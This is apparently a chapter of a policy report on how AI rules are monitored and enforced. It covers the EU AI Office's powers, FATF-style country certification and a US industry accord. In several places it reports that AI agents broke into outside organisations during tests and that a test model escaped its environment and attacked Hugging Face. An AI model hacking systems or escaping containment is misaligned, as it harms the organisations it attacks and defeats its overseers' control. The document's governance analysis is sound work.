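The European Union has given monitoring, verification and enforcement to one public body, the AI Office. The Office oversees general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for them. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the Act treats references to one as references to the other. The officials who judge an American developer therefore work for the institution that also negotiates trade with the United States.

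A company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market is its provider, wherever the company is based. Providers' duties began in August 2025. The Office planned to spend the first year helping them comply, especially those that followed its code of practice, according to EUbusiness. Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. They left the duties for general-purpose models mostly unchanged and gave the Office stronger powers over products built on those models.

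### Duties that apply from the start

Every provider must document how it trained and tested its model, keep the documents current and hand them over on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires each model provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The representative must confirm that the required documents exist and keep copies for ten years after the model's release. A representative who has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations must resign and tell the Office why. The Office could therefore learn of violations from someone close to an American or Chinese company, although the company chooses the representative.

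Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (EU Reporter, 2025), and the Commission can add other models. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice should often arrive before training ends. Similarly, the IAEA now expects design information when a state decides to build a plant. The provider must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* lists the dangers that concern the Commission, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

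The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into specific ones. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission endorsed it in 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta refused in 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

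### From documents to withdrawal

| Articles | What the Commission can do | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 53 and 55 | Receive the provider's documents and incident reports | Monitoring |
| 91 | Demand documents and further information | Monitoring |
| 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | Verification |
| 93 | Require changes; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Enforcement |
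| 101 | Fine the provider | Enforcement |

According to Mondaq, a request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers. The provider still supplies the evidence, so verification in the strict sense begins with Article 92. Under that article, the Office can test a model when the documents leave doubts about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from its Scientific Panel of outside experts. It can ask for access through the interface that customers use, or for deeper access that includes source code. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, whereas Britain's testing institute needs developers' consent.

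Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations. If the Office's evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require the provider to reduce that risk. It can restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Office may talk to the provider before the Commission takes these steps, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. This negotiated process is close to the approach Chayes and Chayes recommended for treaties.

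The maximum fine for a provider is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. A provider can be fined only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

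The 2026 amendments added powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. When the same company makes both the model and the system, the Office supervises the system too. It can inspect premises, order the company to keep records and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. For the company in the example, that would be about €5.5 million a day. Mondaq mentions interviews and inspections of premises only for systems, not for models. This seems backwards, since the most serious dangers usually come from what the model can do.

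### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in the week of 24 August 2026, probably on the Monday. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the Office, gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, spoke about the requests on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A spokesman confirmed them the same day to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn the following weekend, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), which may explain the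 later date.

The Commission sent some of the requests to developers of the most advanced models, asking how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

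The other requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Missing summaries were easy to spot without special access. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries on 7 August and estimated that about 20 more were missing. Checking whether a summary is true is much harder. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission does not plan to audit the training data itself and will instead act on complaints and expert alerts.

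Mätzler reports that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". Under the amended rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but must not answer it falsely. Model providers have a general duty to cooperate, so they have weaker grounds for staying silent. Euractiv reported that a company that fails to answer would get a second request, and that the Commission could fine it for ignoring the second.

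The Commission had more specific questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission before the public knew, The Indian Express reported. They also handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and made formal requests, according to Constantin, following up a report by Luca Bertuzzi (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 9 October Virkkunen convened the Scientific Panel to discuss loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself, topics listed in the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

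In a further request in November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The only steps it has reported so far are requests for information, the mildest of its formal powers.

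### When a model changes

The EU's approach to updates avoids some of the problems of a one-time certificate. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers, a model begins with its main training run, and any later work its developer does on it counts as part of the same model. The developer's existing duties therefore continue when version 1.1 of Tern replaces version 1.0. The guidelines also add together the compute used at each stage, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by splitting its training into separate runs, as a developer could under the hypothetical US-China agreement.

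Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. The new provider's documents can focus on the modification, but if the model has systemic risk, the stricter duties also apply to the new provider.

For Tern, which was trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the line for becoming a provider would be 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to change Tern would stay below it, although a new model trained with half that amount would already meet the threshold for systemic risk. A group that removed Tern's refusals would use a tiny fraction of either figure. The original developer would remain responsible for the original model, but nobody would be responsible as provider for the altered one. The rule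 works for large commercial projects and spares thousands of small businesses that fine-tune models harmlessly. But it is based on compute, and the most dangerous changes can require very little.

The Act has a separate rule for customers who build a new AI system by connecting Tern to other software. If the system is high-risk, a "substantial modification" is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This leaves room for approving changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical devices. However, the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, and they often would not cover an assistant with an email account.

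The Code of Practice has a better test for models with systemic risk. By the time a model goes on sale, its provider must give the Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report when it has reason to think this justification no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include further training, new tools and more compute at run time, so they cover changes that a limit on training compute would miss. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

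The test resembles the aviation rule that reopens a certificate when the assumptions behind it fail. It has the same weakness, because the provider usually learns of the change first and decides whether it matters, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

After release, signatories must monitor how people use their models and give independent evaluators free access to test them. They must also report serious incidents to the Office by fixed deadlines, which the Act itself lacks:

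| Incident | First report due after the provider learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. The Code's deadline for reporting a cyberattack is ten days shorter than California's but two days longer than New York's. The category for cybersecurity breaches is useful because the Act defines a serious incident by harm such as death, property damage or infrastructure failure, and a stolen password may cause none of these at first.

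### Models that never reach the market

Under the Act, a company is a model's provider only if it places the model on the EU market. An American company that trains a research prototype and uses it only in California arguably has no provider duties for that model. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. "Putting into service" can cover a company's own use, but the term applies to AI systems, not models, and only to use in the EU.

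Two passages could support applying the Act to models used only inside a company. A recital, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret a law, exempts models that a company uses only for minor internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from a model's "development". But a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out, and Article 55 applies to providers. The law is probably clear enough for a company that plans to sell its model in Europe and uses it internally first, but much less clear for a prototype that the company never means to sell.

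A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* proposed a middle position. The rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree, and the dispute could well end up in court.

The Act's text gives the Commission some support, because the exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent on the open internet is no longer in a laboratory. However, the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, not escapes. The Commission may have a stronger argument in the Hugging Face case, because Boursorama reports that the agents used two OpenAI models. If one of them was already on sale in Europe, the exclusion would not cover it, since it protects only work done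 before a model reaches the market.

Even if the courts accepted the official's reading, the duty to contain a model would take effect only once containment had failed. That would help the Commission punish an escape, but not inspect a test environment beforehand. Constantin reports that the Commission asks companies whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of, which goes further than this reading. A cautious provider might answer anyway, but one with something to hide could rely on the exclusion to refuse. Amending the law to cover the internal use of models above the systemic-risk threshold would close the gap more reliably than litigation.

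### How much the Office can check for itself

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office enforces definitions over which it has little power. Providers make many of the decisions behind a finding that a model is safe, including what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. The law does not require them to disclose these as choices. The paper proposes a public taxonomy, Tern, that would expose the choices without dictating them. For example, the Office could see that two providers had reached the same conclusion after testing for two days and for two months. That would make reports easier to compare, though it would not establish whether either conclusion was right.

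Independent testing takes skilled staff. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most have technical backgrounds. But the Office has to supervise every provider of a model with systemic risk, and even METR and Redwood's investigation of a single incident left the company's conduct largely unexamined.

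The AI Office is adding outside capacity. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the Scientific Panel in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and has named Professor Abate lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It has also invited companies to bid for technical work on AI safety, including evaluations of AI agents. The Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may be the quickest way to learn what a provider has left out. Until August, it depended heavily on providers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI approached the Commission about access to a model, while cooperation with Anthropic proved more difficult.

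In November 2026 three policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, the signatories ask the Commission to follow its own requests, where necessary, with its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also note that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and ask for the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. They want the EU to back an international technology stability board, and argue that their proposals would benefit European companies.

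Checking the two kinds of claim that the letter singles out, evaluation results and compute, requires different capacities. Evaluation results are easier to check. With access to the model, enough computers and competent staff, the Office could repeat a sample of the provider's tests and add its own. Checking compute would mean examining chip records, repeating pieces of a training run or visiting data centres, many of which are in the United States. Article 91 allows the Commission to request records, but European inspectors have no general right to enter American data centres. Hungary's proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories would help with both kinds of check, but in practice it would need the companies' agreement and probably Washington's.

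Industry complains that there is already too much regulation, and the EU partly agreed when it amended the Act. The recitals to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) acknowledge that late technical standards and slow national preparations had made compliance "heavier than expected". In November, 59 entrepreneurs and scientists, including Yann LeCun and the heads of DeepL and ElevenLabs, wrote to EU leaders asking for binding cuts to red tape (IO+, *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget*, 2026). Their main demand was a large AI budget, on the grounds that Europe has only a fraction of the capital and computing power of the United States and China.

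These complaints apply less to the rules for the most powerful models. The recital is about high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, and few companies train models above 10²⁵ FLOP. For those that do, a safety report costs little compared with training. The burden is more serious for small companies, which must work out which of several categories they belong to and may need a lawyer to do it. More testing by the Office could reduce the paperwork if the Commission relied on its own results and asked for fewer declarations.

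### Regulating the world through one market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the tendency of EU rules to spread abroad when companies would rather follow one strict standard everywhere than make a separate product for Europe. AI models fit this pattern in some respects. If a developer tests whether a model can help with biological weapons in order to sell it in Europe, the results apply everywhere, because the developer uses the same weights in every country. If the AI Office found a safety flaw and ordered the company to fix it, the company would probably fix it worldwide, because keeping a more dangerous version for customers elsewhere would be hard to defend.

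Other parts of the product are easy to separate by region. A company can apply stricter filters only in Europe, release a model there a few months later or keep it out altogether. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that handled images as well as text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. When a company withholds a model, it loses some European customers, and the Office loses its main leverage over that model.

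Withdrawal would also hurt the EU. European companies increasingly depend on a handful of American models, so removing one could do more damage to them than to its developer. This dependence gives Washington leverage too. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) responded in June to American restrictions on access to two Anthropic models for users outside the United States, and warned that such cut-offs were becoming normal. The United States had dropped the restrictions by mid-July, according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*. Before threatening to ban a model, the Commission would have to consider that the American government might cut off others or retaliate in trade. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

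The fines invite the same retaliation as a ban, and would otherwise be a more credible threat. They are also limited by the Act itself, which does not apply to AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes and can do little about a Chinese model whose weights are already on computers around the world.

Countries outside the EU benefit from the AI Office's tests without paying for them, but have no say in what the Office tests or how it interprets the results. They also have no right to the evidence, although the Commission can share confidential information with other governments under agreed terms. A government in Africa or Asia that distrusts American companies may trust the Commission more, but it would still be relying on a foreign regulator that has European industry and trade to protect.

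The EU seems to want AI rules that reach beyond its own market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, while critics within the EU complained about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with American legislators, but said that it would take time. On 1 December EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Hungary's technology minister, Zoltan Tanach, wanted the EU to take the initiative and speak with one voice.

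## The Financial Action Task Force: reviewing governments and listing the failures

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It reviews governments and publishes the names of those that fall short. The pressure to comply comes from banks and other financial institutions in nearly every market, which would prefer not to risk dealing with a listed country. Robert Trager of Oxford University proposed a body like FATF for AI in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026. The EU's influence over AI developers, by contrast, comes from controlling access to its own market.

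### Forty recommendations and eleven outcomes

G7 leaders created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. RUSI's *FATF Has Declared War on Fraud* (2026) links the FATF's founding to the cocaine boom of the 1980s, when unprecedented amounts of criminal money flowed into banks. The FATF has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards.

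Those standards are 40 Recommendations, under which governments should, among other things, make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify customers and report suspicious transactions, and set up an office to analyse the reports. The Recommendations are not legally binding until a government writes them into national law.

Officials from other countries, working for the FATF or one of its regional partners, then evaluate the result. For technical compliance, they compare the country's laws with each Recommendation, which is mostly desk work. For effectiveness, they judge whether the system achieves 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute launderers and confiscate their profits. To do this, they spend about two weeks in the country questioning police, prosecutors, regulators and banks, and reviewing cases and statistics.

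The two kinds of rating can differ widely. Monaco complied with 39 of the 40 Recommendations by December 2024, according to Monaco Tribune's *FATF* (2025). But the FATF had put it on its list of problem countries that June and kept it there for another 22 months, because its new laws had to produce results first. WebTimeMedias' *Monaco sort de la liste grise du GAFI* (2026) reports that Monaco's financial supervisor grew from 6 to 20 staff and its financial intelligence unit from 20 to 80. Monaco also fined about 15 companies a total of almost €10 million between December 2025 and September 2026. After a last visit by evaluators, the FATF removed it from the list on 30 October.

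Poor ratings trigger a closer review. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country qualified if it received a "low" rating on six of the 11 outcomes, refused to publish its evaluation, or an FATF member nominated it over a specific risk. It then normally had a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to list it. For the new round, which began in late 2025, the FATF gives priority to its own members, most high-income countries, and countries whose financial sectors exceed $10 billion. It puts the least developed countries under closer review only if it considers them a significant risk, and gives them two years to improve.

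The FATF keeps two lists. The 18 countries on the grey list after the October meeting have agreed to action plans with deadlines. The black list is for countries with more serious weaknesses, currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. According to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by the Finnish financial regulator, the FATF wants its members to close the accounts through which North Korean banks make payments abroad and to restrict Iranian banks from opening branches. For Myanmar it asks only for closer checks, but it will consider stronger measures if the country makes no further progress by February 2027.

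### Banks impose the cost

The FATF asks its members to do almost nothing against countries on the grey list. FIN-FSA notes that members do not have to apply extra checks to these countries, and that the FATF tells banks not to cut off whole classes of customers. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) states that American banks' duties come from US law, not the FATF. The EU is stricter and requires banks to make extra checks for countries on its own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's.

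Banks often go further than these rules require. As Trager explains, a bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face billions in fines and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from customers in a listed country and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $5 billion penalty. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, so it does better to leave. Much of the grey list's force therefore comes from banks leaving listed countries, which the FATF officially discourages.

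### How much a listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimates that grey-listing cuts capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average, with falls in direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows. The paper covers 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Because the weaknesses that lead the FATF to list a country might have put investors off anyway, the paper separates the effect of listing from other influences using lasso, a machine-learning method that selects the relevant factors from a long list of candidates, such as economic growth, global interest rates and credit ratings. A small part of the money seems to have moved into informal channels.

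A newer estimate is much lower than the IMF's. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. When they compared flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $25 billion, the IMF estimate implies a loss of $1.9 billion, and the newer one $325 million to $650 million.

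The gap exists partly because Lagarda and Verastegui deliberately left out what banks and investors did during the evaluation, before any announcement. Their figure therefore probably understates the whole cost. They found that only 40 to 70 percent of the lost inflows returned once a country left the list, and they attribute the incomplete recovery to the cost of rebuilding relationships between banks. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

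Kida and Paetzold cite research on payment messages between banks that found a 7 to 10 percent drop in the number of payments sent to listed countries, but also a study of 38 tax havens that found little effect. On balance, the lists do seem to hurt the countries on them, but Lagarda and Verastegui point out that their results do not measure whether listing reduces crime.

### Box-ticking, poor countries and politics

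RUSI's *Beyond Integrity* (2026) calls the current compliance regime "ineffective" and argues that the FATF should focus on reducing crime. Lagarda and Verastegui cite research arguing that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. The FATF has partly accepted the criticism, since its new round of reviews gives more weight to results (FATF (2025)). Monaco's experience suggests that this has some effect, although fines and new staff show that the regulator is more active without establishing that laundering has fallen.

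The countries that a listing hurts most are often the least able to avoid one. Lagarda and Verastegui review research that links listing to cuts in development aid. The FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* that evaluators have rated effectiveness as low on 84 percent of the outcomes they assessed across the least developed countries. A government with a handful of trained prosecutors cannot change that in a year or two. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FATF agreed to tailor its assessments for such countries.

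Politics also affects which countries are listed. The United States and its European allies nominated Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022. By mid-2021 Pakistan had largely completed 26 of the 27 items in its first action plan. That July India's foreign minister told members of his party that their government had helped keep Pakistan on the list, which Pakistan took as proof that the process was political. No G7 country has ever been listed, but the FATF has listed other members, including South Africa from 2023 to 2025.

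### Trager's AI standards body

Trager's article develops the idea of jurisdictional certification from the 2023 paper by Trager and colleagues. Their International AI Organization would certify a country after checking that it had written the international standards into law and could enforce them. The check would probably use a set of outcomes like the FATF's 11. In one version, countries would have to license frontier models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Countries could ban imports whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to export chips to that country.

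The paper also proposes a way to discourage free-riding. Punishing a country costs the punisher money, so each government would prefer that others did it. Trager and his co-authors would make the trade restrictions themselves a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading as usual with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate. Governments would then have to organise to avoid enforcement, rather than to achieve it as they normally must. They admitted that the arrangement could also unravel if one of a few key markets left, since others might follow.

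In the 2026 version, governments would found the body through a summit or ministerial declaration, which Trager thinks they could do within months. Its standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require companies to accept outside monitoring and safety evaluations. They could also let AI systems develop their own successors only under strict supervision and in a way that people can stop. Governments would write the standards into national law. The body would certify the countries that met them, flag those that did not, and ask members to trade AI technology only with certified countries.

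These goods include advanced chips, cloud services and the most capable models. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, Germany could withhold optical equipment, South Korea could withhold memory, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials. To monitor compliance, the body would collect data from the companies that provide computing power to frontier developers, and developers would agree to share information directly. Trager concedes that the scheme would leave gaps.

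Wagman (2026), who once chaired the FATF's risk group, makes a similar case in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*. She proposes that panels of public and private experts assess companies as well as states. The panels would judge real-world results, because she expects detailed technical rules to be obsolete within months.

### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a "technology stability board" modelled on a different financial institution, the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to look for risks that could spread across borders and recommend responses. Members promise to implement agreed standards and review one another's progress, but the board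 cannot give governments orders, and it has no equivalent of the task force's grey list to make banks react. Its June 2026 report on financial firms' use of AI is typical. It collects 12 non-binding practices and creates no new standards, according to Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026).

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described a more ambitious plan in September, in which the proposed board would evaluate models before release (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). The Financial Stability Board does not examine individual products, so this part of the plan would need technical staff and a right of access to models, a right that Britain's testing institute found it did not have.

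The plan has support in Europe. CityNews' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen wanted to work with Canada and others on evaluation, verification and early warning. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, was more suspicious of the wider debate and said that calls to slow AI down served the American companies already in the lead. In November Carney discussed AI with Xi Jinping and urged governments to coordinate their oversight, but EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) notes that the Canadian account of the meeting named no mechanism or timetable. On 3 December Solomon told reporters that Canada wanted to set something up very quickly. He did not directly answer when they asked whether the board would be created (Global News (2026)).

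| | FATF | Trager's AI body | Technology stability board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it observes | National laws and how well authorities apply them | National AI laws, with data from cloud companies and developers | Models before release, according to Solomon |
| Who judges | Officials from other countries, then the members by consensus | The body itself; its voting rules are open | Not settled |
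| What follows a failure | A public listing, after which banks charge more or leave | Loss of trade in chips, cloud services and models | Recommendations only, if it copies the Financial Stability Board |
| When the technology changes | New standards, then years of reviews | New standards soon after an incident | A fresh evaluation of each model |

Both proposals face an obstacle in the Carolina Principles, which the United States drafted and the G20 countries endorsed in September. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles advise governments against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. They are not binding, and a body that only sets standards for national regulators might not count as a regulatory body. But a government that wants to stay out can now cite the principles as its reason.

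### What a review of laws would miss

Trager argues that it would be easy to verify whether a country had adopted the standards, since anyone can read its laws and the body would not have to send inspectors. This is true, but reading a law may not show which incidents it covers. California had an AI incident reporting law in July 2026, and its officials concluded that it did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Reviewers who only read the statute could have given the state a good mark.

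The FATF dealt with this problem by adding effectiveness ratings, and an AI body could do the same. Reviewers could ask how many incidents the regulator heard about and how soon, how often it visited a laboratory, and whether a failed test ever delayed a release. They would have less evidence than in finance, because the bank at the other end of every payment has its own record, while an internal test may leave no record outside the company that ran it.

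Trager's plan to use data from compute providers would partly solve this, because a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, much as a bank sees payments. The plan works best for developers that rent their computers, but Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Usage data would show the size of a training run but hardly anything about what the model can do.

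A country's certificate, like a company's ISO certificate, would remain valid after a model was updated. But the international body would not learn how well the national regulator had dealt with the new version until the next review. The FATF's current round of reviews will take nearly six years, and ICAO's audits of aviation regulators have the same weakness.

Trager replies that standards can change quickly when they need to, and points out that the FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Getting countries to apply new rules takes longer. The FATF extended its standards to cryptocurrencies in 2019, and Wagman says that more than 120 countries have now adopted that framework. Yet in October 2026 the FATF was still looking for ways to speed up implementation in the countries where such assets matter most.

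### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept reviewers

Chatham House, the London think tank, argues that the United States has no reason to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home. It also argues that China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential model weights and training processes. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that neither country is likely to trust the other enough to hold back.

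Trager's design avoids part of this because national regulators would deal with the companies, and international reviewers would never see model weights. Trager and his co-authors chose this arrangement in 2023 partly to keep trade secrets from leaking through an international inspectorate. They still expected some difficulty, because a body needs to know a lot about how the best models work to set good technical standards.

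The FATF is also a precedent for foreign review, since the United States and China are both members and have let officials from other countries grade their laws. The FATF adopted its latest evaluation of the United States in October 2026, for publication in December. But the United States gains a lot from the FATF, whose lists work largely because banks everywhere need dollars. A review of AI laws would mostly put pressure on American companies, and the White House has already rejected new global structures for AI.

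Trager thinks both powers would probably join anyway if their trading partners did. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for how that might begin. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil, together with EU members, would require tests before deployment and independent audits for access to their combined markets. This group would be harder to threaten than the EU alone, but it would have to stay united while Washington offered its members separate deals, and many of their companies depend on American models.

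### Chips are not dollars

The bank in the earlier example left a listed country because it had little to lose by leaving. Suppose instead that a company sells $10 billion worth of chips a year to a listed country, with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5 billion penalty. Its expected loss is still $5 million, which is trivial compared with the sales it would give up by leaving. Chip companies would therefore not stop selling to listed countries voluntarily, and governments would have to force them to.

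Those governments would also have to act together, because a supplier that kept selling would gain the others' customers. The 2023 paper proposes copying existing export-control groups, whose members agree not to undercut one another, and taking away the certificate of any country that breaks the agreement. But the United States, home of the leading chip designers, is an unlikely partner at present. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China on the condition of a 25 percent fee on sales (Babic and Wong 2026) rather than compliance with safety rules.

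Refusing chips also takes longer to work than refusing payments. A bank can close an account in a day, but chips already in a data centre keep working for years, so an embargo would mainly delay the next generation of models. Withholding cloud services and models that run on the developer's servers would work better, because a company can switch them off at once. The closest existing idea is a "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in June, which would give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*), though as a way around American restrictions rather than a reward for good regulation.

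The suppliers that Trager names have some leverage over Washington, since American chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan, which rely on Dutch machines. Taiwan seems very unlikely to use that leverage, because its defence depends so much on the United States. An AI list would therefore probably put the most pressure on smaller countries, as the grey list does, and draw the same complaint about politics. If the main developers' home countries adopted strict rules, that pressure could still help stop a company from training its next model in a country without any. That country would have to import tens of thousands of chips, and a few suppliers acting together could refuse to send them.

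## Two American actions of 2026: an accord and a suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department, without needing other suppliers to join it, ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its AI models. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 29 September the same administration signed a voluntary accord with six companies, under which outsiders would check the companies' safety controls. The public never saw the evidence for the June order, which took effect at once. The accord's checks are meant to provide independent evidence, but companies face no penalty for failing a check or never having one.

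### Four layers of control

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has 308 words, by the count in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, with Elon Musk for his company xAI, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

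1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
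4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers more than much of the law on AI incidents because it includes training. It would cover a research prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, even if the developer never meant to release it.

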